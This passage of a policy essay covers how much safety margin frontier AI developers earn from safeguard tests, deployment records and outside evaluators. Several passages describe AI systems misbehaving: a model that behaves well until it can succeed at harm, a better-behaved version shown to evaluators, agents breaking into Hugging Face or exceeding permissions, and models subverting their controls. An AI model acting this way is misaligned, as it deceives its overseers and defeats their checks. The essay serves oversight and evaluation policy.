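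Safeguards also have to run on all of a model's traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on traffic from its contractors. According to Webull, Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there could be other gaps. Red-teamers who attack the public service can't find a gap like this. To find one, the developer has to send test requests through every route people use to reach the model.

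### How much credit, and for how long

The credit scale for elicitation can also apply to safeguards. The shares are again a matter of judgement, and the last column starts from the illustrative factor of 5.

| Credit | Evidence about safeguards | A factor of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | A high share of known attacks blocked, or tests of a different version or a different kind of harm | 5 |
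| One quarter | Effort measured by skilled, well-paid red-teamers on the version in service, for the harm in question | 3.3 |
| One half | The same, plus automated attacks, an outside team with access to classifier scores, separate tests of bans, and checks of every access route | 2.2 |
| Three quarters | The same, plus continuous testing after release and drills showing that the developer can repair or restrict the model in time | 1.5 |
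| Full | Not available, because new attacks and theft remain possible | 1 |

In every row above "none", the measured effort must also support the risk estimate. If a thorough test finds an easy universal jailbreak, the developer must raise the estimate, and the failed safeguards earn no credit for having been tested thoroughly.

Anthropic's evidence from May 2025 would earn a quarter at most. Anthropic tested the classifiers it was about to release, but its best figures on the effort needed to bypass classifiers came from older versions and from chemical questions.

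Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". Red-teamers attack the classifiers with that margin in place, so their results already include its benefit, and crediting it separately would count it twice.

The credit should lapse, and the component return to its default, when any of these things happens:

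- the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or opens a new way to use it;
- someone obtains a useful set of answers with clearly less effort than the safety case assumed;
- a serious jailbreak becomes public and the developer misses its own deadline for dealing with it;
- three months pass without a new test.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic promised to reassess at least once a year and to take corrective action within 30 days of learning about a meaningful change. A year is too long, given that the company's automated comparison covered three generations of classifiers in under five months. Frequent retesting needn't delay releases much if an automated attack takes only a day or two.

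## Deployment track records

A developer can also ask for a smaller margin because its model has been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe. This is weak evidence, even though it comes from real users and attackers rather than a laboratory test, because a dangerous model would usually get through its first year without a catastrophe too. Suppose a safe model never causes a catastrophe and a dangerous one has a 1% chance of causing one each year (invented numbers). A year without a catastrophe then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Reaching the earlier standard of 12 would take about 247 such years.

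### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of an event in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no events at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the same calculation limited what a run of failed attempts could prove about a model's abilities.

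To show that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 model-years (a model-year is one model in use for one year), a developer would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. If companies kept 100 frontier models in service, that would take 300 years. Showing that a model meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 used in the earlier examples would take 3,000 years.

Counting a track record in smaller units, such as conversations, doesn't lower the bound on catastrophes per year. A developer with a billion conversations and no catastrophe can claim a rate below 3 per billion conversations, but if the model has a billion conversations a year, that bound still allows up to three catastrophes a year.

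### What software engineers found

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with the software that flies airliners, for which a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior beliefs should conclude after a program has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours is

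t/(t + s).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

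Developers also fix faults as they find them, so a program should improve during testing. But the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

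Both papers argue that nobody could establish the safety of such software by watching it run, not that it is unsafe. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by this but objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier work. The level of safety testers can demonstrate depends on the system and their budget. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, and the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program checking the answers could be trusted. AI developers have the same problem because a model put through a million simulated tasks may recognise the simulation.

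### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The last column below gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a single such event to show, at 95% confidence, that it does no worse than human drivers.

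| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need at least 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles without a death. To estimate a death rate at the human level to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, and a lower death rate would take even longer to measure.

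### Starting from a prior argument

Reviewers have usually seen design documents and test results before they examine the operating record. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the record, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify such a distribution in detail, and when there are few or no failures, its assumed shape can determine the answer.

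Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed for driverless cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then finds the distribution that fits this statement and gives the least reassuring result. After a record with no failures, that worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above the limit p. A system just above the limit is unacceptable but produces clean records almost as often as an acceptable one, so it is the hardest kind to rule out. After n clean trials,

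odds that the rate is within the limit = θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

The part in square brackets, raised to the power n, is the likelihood ratio of the clean record.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent maintains a company's servers, and the company will accept a serious outage in at most 1 task in 1,000. From earlier tests, the company is 80% confident that the true rate is no more than 1 in 100,000, so the odds start at 4 to 1. A thousand tasks without an outage have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which raises the odds to 10.8 to 1, or 91.5%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,570 clean tasks, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three, so using the evidence from earlier tests reduces the testing needed by nearly half.

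For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the target at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. After 43 deaths, the method required 79 billion miles to support a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, about 16 times as many as the standard calculation requires. The method cannot support a claim that a car is safer than the target, however many miles it drives without a death.

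By the same formula, a clean record adds little assurance about catastrophes. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per model-year, the target is 1 in a million, and a reviewer is 90% confident that the model meets the target. Reaching 95% confidence that the model is within the limit would take about 7,500 clean model-years. Fifty clean model-years, more than any developer is likely to have for one model, would raise that confidence only to 90.04%. Practically all of the assurance would still come from the capability tests, audits and safeguard tests behind the original 90%.

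### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have about as good a safety record as any AI system that makes safety-critical decisions without a person in control. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 82% (841) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Waymo also reports 95% (55) fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, which implies about 3 instead of 58.

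The injury numbers are far too large to be luck. Even if there had been no deaths, the distance driven would barely reach the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed, and Waymo has changed its software during that driving.

An average can also hide a city where the cars do worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin.

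In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the regulators acted after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had been offering those rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

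The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo has used human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that the data came only from pre-mapped urban roads. Hundreds of millions of miles of driving had provided much more evidence about ordinary streets than about a closed freeway lane at night. Waymo also says that these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in a count of crashes.

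### Why the method works less well for AI catastrophes

Waymo has advantages that a frontier AI developer lacks. It knows how many miles its cars drove, a crash is hard to miss, human drivers provide a benchmark, and most road users aren't trying to make the cars fail.

Each new model also needs a largely new track record. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a car's record carries over to a new version after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor had strong evidence about the old design and has only a comparison for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993, noting that nobody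 had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Developers release a new AI model mainly because it can do more, so 99% confidence that it is no more dangerous will be hard to defend.

Attempts to misuse a model aren't independent trials, because attackers share methods and one published jailbreak can raise the success rate overnight. A period without incidents may only mean that nobody capable has tried. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse in the eleven months when its contractors' traffic bypassed the biological classifiers, so a developer can have a clean record even when a safeguard doesn't cover all of its traffic.

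Copies of a model add fewer independent trials than they seem to. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs still tended to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Copies of one AI model don't even have separate designs. If a failure depends on something that all copies encounter in the same month, such as a new attack or a change in the news, a million copies running for a year provide 12 trials, not 12 million. A year without failures then rules out only failure rates above about 22% a month.

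The harm per failure can grow even if the failure rate stays the same. An agent that exceeds its permissions in 1 task in 10,000 is a nuisance when it edits documents, but the same failure rate could be disastrous in an agent that controls a power grid. A reviewer can learn something about how often lapses happen from years of harmless lapses by weaker models, but very little about how much harm future lapses will cause.

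The hardest case is a model that behaves well until it has a good chance of succeeding at something harmful. Until then, its record is identical to a harmless model's, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however long the record is. If someone is looking for slips, it is reasonable to hope they would find some, because the model would need to be very patient and never make a mistake, and some of its millions of copies might act too early. But this is a reason for monitoring rather than for a smaller concealment component.

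### What a record can do

Track records are very good at exposing frequent faults. If a model completes 3 million tasks without a certain error, its developer can put the error rate below 1 in a million, provided the tasks are independent and the developer would have noticed the error. Real use can also reveal threat scenarios that testers did not anticipate.

Near misses are even more useful because they happen more often than catastrophes. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 per year and thinks that 1 in 1,000 serious near misses would turn into one. It should then expect about one serious near miss per century. If it has two in the first year, at least one of its estimates is almost certainly wrong, and the reviewer can learn this before any catastrophe happens. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This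 kind of event should prompt a check of the developer's estimates.

In principle, a low near-miss rate can also support a smaller margin. With the same 1-in-1,000 ratio, a developer could show a catastrophe rate below 1 in 10,000 per model-year by showing a near-miss rate below 1 in 10. That takes 30 model-years without a near miss, instead of 30,000 without a catastrophe. But this reduction depends entirely on the ratio, which is invented here, and nobody has the data to estimate it for AI. If 1 near miss in 10 became a catastrophe, the same 30 model-years would only show a catastrophe rate below 1 in 100. A reviewer can use near misses to reject a risk estimate much sooner than to confirm one.

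A developer can make other predictions whose accuracy will be known within months, such as how many jailbreak attempts its monitors will detect or how many accounts it will ban. If these turn out badly wrong, the reviewer has less reason to trust the estimates that nobody can check.

Developers can also build a record gradually, somewhat as aviation regulators extend approvals in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of a driverless car's deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance that the car will run without failure for a set period. Early stages keep exposure small, and safe operation during them tightens the estimate for later stages. This limits the damage from common faults, but the objections about adaptive attackers and models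 that wait to misbehave still apply.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can sometimes estimate how often a failure will happen before seeing one. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refuses today may still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured this chance for each question in a small test set and looked at how the highest values grew as the number of questions increased.

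They found a regular pattern. Call the highest chance one would expect among n questions Q(n). The logarithm of Q(n) shrinks towards zero as a power of n, so every tenfold increase in questions divides it by roughly the same number. In this invented example, that number is 2:

| Number of questions | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻², or 1% |
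| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹, or 10% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers and might report a clean result. But according to the forecast, 100,000 users could include one whose question gets a dangerous answer a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then comparing forecasts made from small samples with results from the full sets. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. Across their tests of the single worst question, the method's forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power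 or avoiding shutdown.

An error of a factor of 10 would still use up an entire tenfold safety margin. For most of the misuse tests, the researchers also measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas, rather than the chance of any useful answer. Their forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, while forecasting from 1,000 questions to a billion would mean extending the curve by a factor of a million.

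The bigger limitation is that the future questions came from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who learn from each refusal, or users who find new uses for a model. They suggest applying the method to live traffic, where the developer can keep updating the forecast as use changes. That is probably its best use for a reviewer, because a rising curve gives a reason to act before the first failure. A flat curve is modest evidence, and it covers only the kinds of questions people already ask.

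### What a record needs before it earns credit

A developer that submits a track record should have to supply four things:

- **Exposure counts.** These should cover the uses in which the harm could have occurred, broken down by model version and setting. Waymo's mileage by city is a good example.
- **A detection rate.** The developer can measure this by planting realistic incidents in its own traffic and counting how many its monitors catch.
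- **Incident definitions.** The developer should fix these in advance and include near misses, or it can tidy up the record by reclassifying events.
- **Comparable use.** The users, tools, permissions and safeguards in the record should match those in the request. Evidence from a chatbot doesn't carry over to an agent that can spend money.

The first two can shrink an impressive record dramatically. If monitors catch a share d of incidents, the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(d × n). Suppose a developer reports a billion conversations in a year with no serious biological misuse. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 touches on dangerous biology, the relevant exposure is 100,000. If the monitors catch 20% of planted cases, the record is worth 20,000 fully monitored conversations. The upper bound is then 3 in 20,000, which allows for 15 incidents that year, all of them undetected. (These numbers are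 invented too.)

A developer can't assemble such a record afterwards. The European Commission's safety chapter warns that the information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before anyone knows it matters. Developers who sign it therefore accept that they need to track this information from the start. They also commit to monitoring their models after release and using the results to update their risk assessments.

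Together with attack tests, a record that meets all four conditions can support a cut in the safeguard-failure component for misuse that people attempt often. It can help a little with later capability gains if the developer has watched how users extend the model with new tools. It does not support a cut for concealment, and it supports one for missing scenarios only through incidents that the developer found and added to its risk estimate.

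## Who produces the evidence and who checks it

The developer that wants a smaller margin usually supplies the evidence for it. It has the model, the training data, the logs and the staff who know where the tests are weak. It also has a stake in the outcome, because a favourable result can bring a release forward by months. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the company Humane Intelligence, objected at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

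A developer can distort the evidence without lying. Its staff may stop looking for bugs in a test once the score is low enough, or choose the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it.

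### Producing, reproducing and checking

An outside evaluator can produce new evidence, reproduce the developer's evidence, or check the reasoning from the evidence to a conclusion. Developers may call any of these external review, but each catches different mistakes.

Evaluators who design their own tests can find dangers that the developer never looked for. OpenAI describes its independent lab work as outside teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, those teams tested areas such as deception, planning for laboratory work and offensive hacking.

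Repeating the developer's own test can expose bugs, weak elicitation and selective reporting. But if the test measures the wrong ability, the second team will get the same misleading score. The second team also needs to know it has the right model. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, discusses the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. A dishonest developer could similarly give evaluators a better-behaved version than the one its customers use.

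A reviewer who checks the reasoning looks for conclusions that don't follow and for doubts that were dropped before publication. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such a reviewer can spot a weak argument but has to take much of the underlying data on trust.

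Such a check can still change the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some of the most severe risks, which may arise while the company is using a model internally. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who receives only the model can't examine those controls.

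### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly pollution audits. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

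They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. The other group had new rules for two years:

- Each factory received a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from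 the incentives rather than from hiring more honest auditors.

By these numbers, a clean report from the old audits was weak evidence that a factory met the limit. Of every 100 factories, 93 got a clean report. If those included all 41 factories that really met the limit, they also included 52 of the 59 that didn't, or 88%. A clean report therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.88, or about 1.1, in favor of compliance, and lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

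If the 80% reduction applied equally to particulates, about 10 of the 59 dirty factories (18%) would still get a clean report. The likelihood ratio would rise to about 5.7, and the chance that a factory with a clean report was over the limit would fall to 20%. These figures are rough because the 80% is an average across pollutants and the calculation ignores the factories' later improvement.

More generally, let h be the chance that a dangerous model gets a clean report because of who writes the report, even if the test itself is perfect. Every safe model passes and a share h of the dangerous ones appear to pass, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed

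1/h.

The earlier standard of 12 therefore requires h to be at most about 8%, a limit that even the reformed Gujarat audits would not meet. A developer gains little by spending another year refining a test if the reviewer can't trust the reported result.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be easy to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the reviewer could use it to pay evaluators at a fixed rate. Repeat checks would also work for capability tests and safeguards. After the first evaluator reports, the reviewer could draw a random sample of the tests and have a second team rerun them. Neither the developer nor the first evaluator would know in advance which tests would be in the sample.

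Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas many auditors could measure the smoke from a factory. These organisations also specialise, SecureBio in biology and Apollo in deceptive behaviour, so a random draw could assign either one the other's work. While qualified evaluators are scarce, the reviewer can at least choose one instead of leaving the choice to the developer.

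Repeat checks also work best when a second measurement can show whether the first was right. A technician can check a chimney reading by taking another, but a second team may miss a model's hidden aim for the same reason the first team did. The Gujarat reforms would therefore help more with the under-elicitation and safeguard components than with concealment.

AI evaluators depend on developers somewhat differently from how the Gujarat auditors depended on factories. Those auditors needed the factories' fees. METR relies mainly on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it gets significant free use of the companies' models, and it can't do this kind of work without their permission. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite its writers back. A legal right of access would solve this problem, unlike a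 central fund.

Duflo and her colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so nobody knows how well central payment or repeat checks would work alone. An AI regulator that adopts only the convenient parts shouldn't expect the full 80%.

### The European definition of independence

Under the safety chapter of the EU Code, developers test models themselves and also bring in "independent external" evaluators. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk and adequate information security.

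METR's funding appears to satisfy the financial part of the criteria for independence. Whether free tokens and a desk in the developer's office amount to operational dependence is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out similar criteria, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Under the chapter, a developer that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator may continue, but it has to account for the extra uncertainty from the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This in effect widens the margin, since the margin exists to cover uncertainty.

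That principle is right, because a shortage of evaluators leaves the reviewer just as uncertain even when the developer isn't to blame for it. But the chapter doesn't say how much margin to add, so a developer could search half-heartedly for an evaluator and then add almost nothing. A reviewer can prevent this by publishing in advance how much margin a developer must add if it has no evaluator.

Someone in government also has to read the results. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also asked for a dedicated channel where employees could report problems anonymously. Such a channel would help uncover evidence that an evaluator doesn't know to ask for.

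### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside developers. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- evaluators with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings;
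- several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree with each other and with company staff;
- openness about methods, findings and terms, with unfiltered access to the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication.

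OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training.

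| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | The Forum's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Set separately for each project; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more | Equal to that of the company's senior risk assessors |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers its computing costs | None that depends on findings, and no other significant business |
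| Scope | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | One or two agreed topics for each assessor | Models, serious incidents, and practices from training to safeguards |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; METR may disclose that it happened and whether it mattered | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect on their conclusions | Only for intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety |
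| Delay | METR published a week after its first assessment ended | OpenAI may ask for a delay | A redaction process with a time limit |
| Veto | None over publication | None over whole reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | None |

The two programmes differ most in access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter employees with bad news.

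OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, so the first round may be a trial run.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thinks the four choices are good but that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. He also finds that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may be useful, but a reviewer shouldn't count it as an independent check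 without seeing the terms.

By 4 December, Nightingale researchers had said that limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, Apollo's right to explain why will be valuable. Without it, OpenAI could point to four months of outside scrutiny that found no problem, and the reviewer wouldn't know that Apollo had been unable to look in the right place.

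### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's first assessment under its arrangement with Anthropic shows how redaction can affect a review even when the company has no veto. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. That is about half a person-year of work, a lot for an outside review but very little compared with the company's own effort.

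METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish this conclusion freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

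This is a fair reason, since publishing a training method could increase the risk METR was assessing if it sped up every competitor. But outsiders then have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The arrangement is still better than the one METR used earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models, and METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so information stayed secret if nobody acted. When a company has to request redactions instead, METR can publish the information unless the company objects, and can report any objection.

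A reviewer with legal powers can avoid much of this conflict by reading the unredacted version in confidence. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful but keeps them within OpenAI's own governance. An essay in Just Security points out that the committee's decisions aren't public, and that its existence didn't stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to its chatbot despite calls for caution. A decision about safety margins should rest on evidence that at least one qualified person outside the company has seen in full.

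### Whether companies act on the findings

Outside evaluation improves safety only if somebody responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. Stephen Casper and three co-authors identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the companies' own standards.

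Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

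The 86% overstates how often companies did nothing. A company may fix a flaw quietly, especially if an announcement would help attackers, or may already have been working on it. The figure also depends on judgments about whether each response was proportionate, and Casper has a position in this debate, having argued for early regulation and signed the Evaluator Forum's letter. But a reviewer can't give credit for undisclosed repairs, so the figure is a fair measure of how often outsiders can't confirm a response.

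A developer requesting a smaller margin should answer every adverse finding in writing, by fixing the problem, rebutting the finding or accepting a higher risk estimate. Until the developer answers a finding, the component it concerns should stay at its default. Otherwise the developer can get credit for inviting evaluators while ignoring what they find.

California is trying to give such answers more legal weight. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, is a guide to implementing the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. The law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

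This approach suits a field in which companies have most of the expertise, but it depends on verification that barely exists yet. The Carnegie report calls on California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until that happens, the state will mostly be trusting companies' claims without verifying them.

The report's contributor list also shows how small the field is. One of its writers works at Transluce, another has since moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These ties don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but they do explain why OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and why a reviewer should ask evaluators about recent and expected jobs as well as payments.

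### Verifying claims or publishing evidence

Evaluators disagree about what they should do inside these companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they organize their work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four such claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable.

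Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

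Cotra calls this "evidence transparency" and gives three reasons for it. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to repeat it. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from speed, could take part in setting standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. In its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, METR described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

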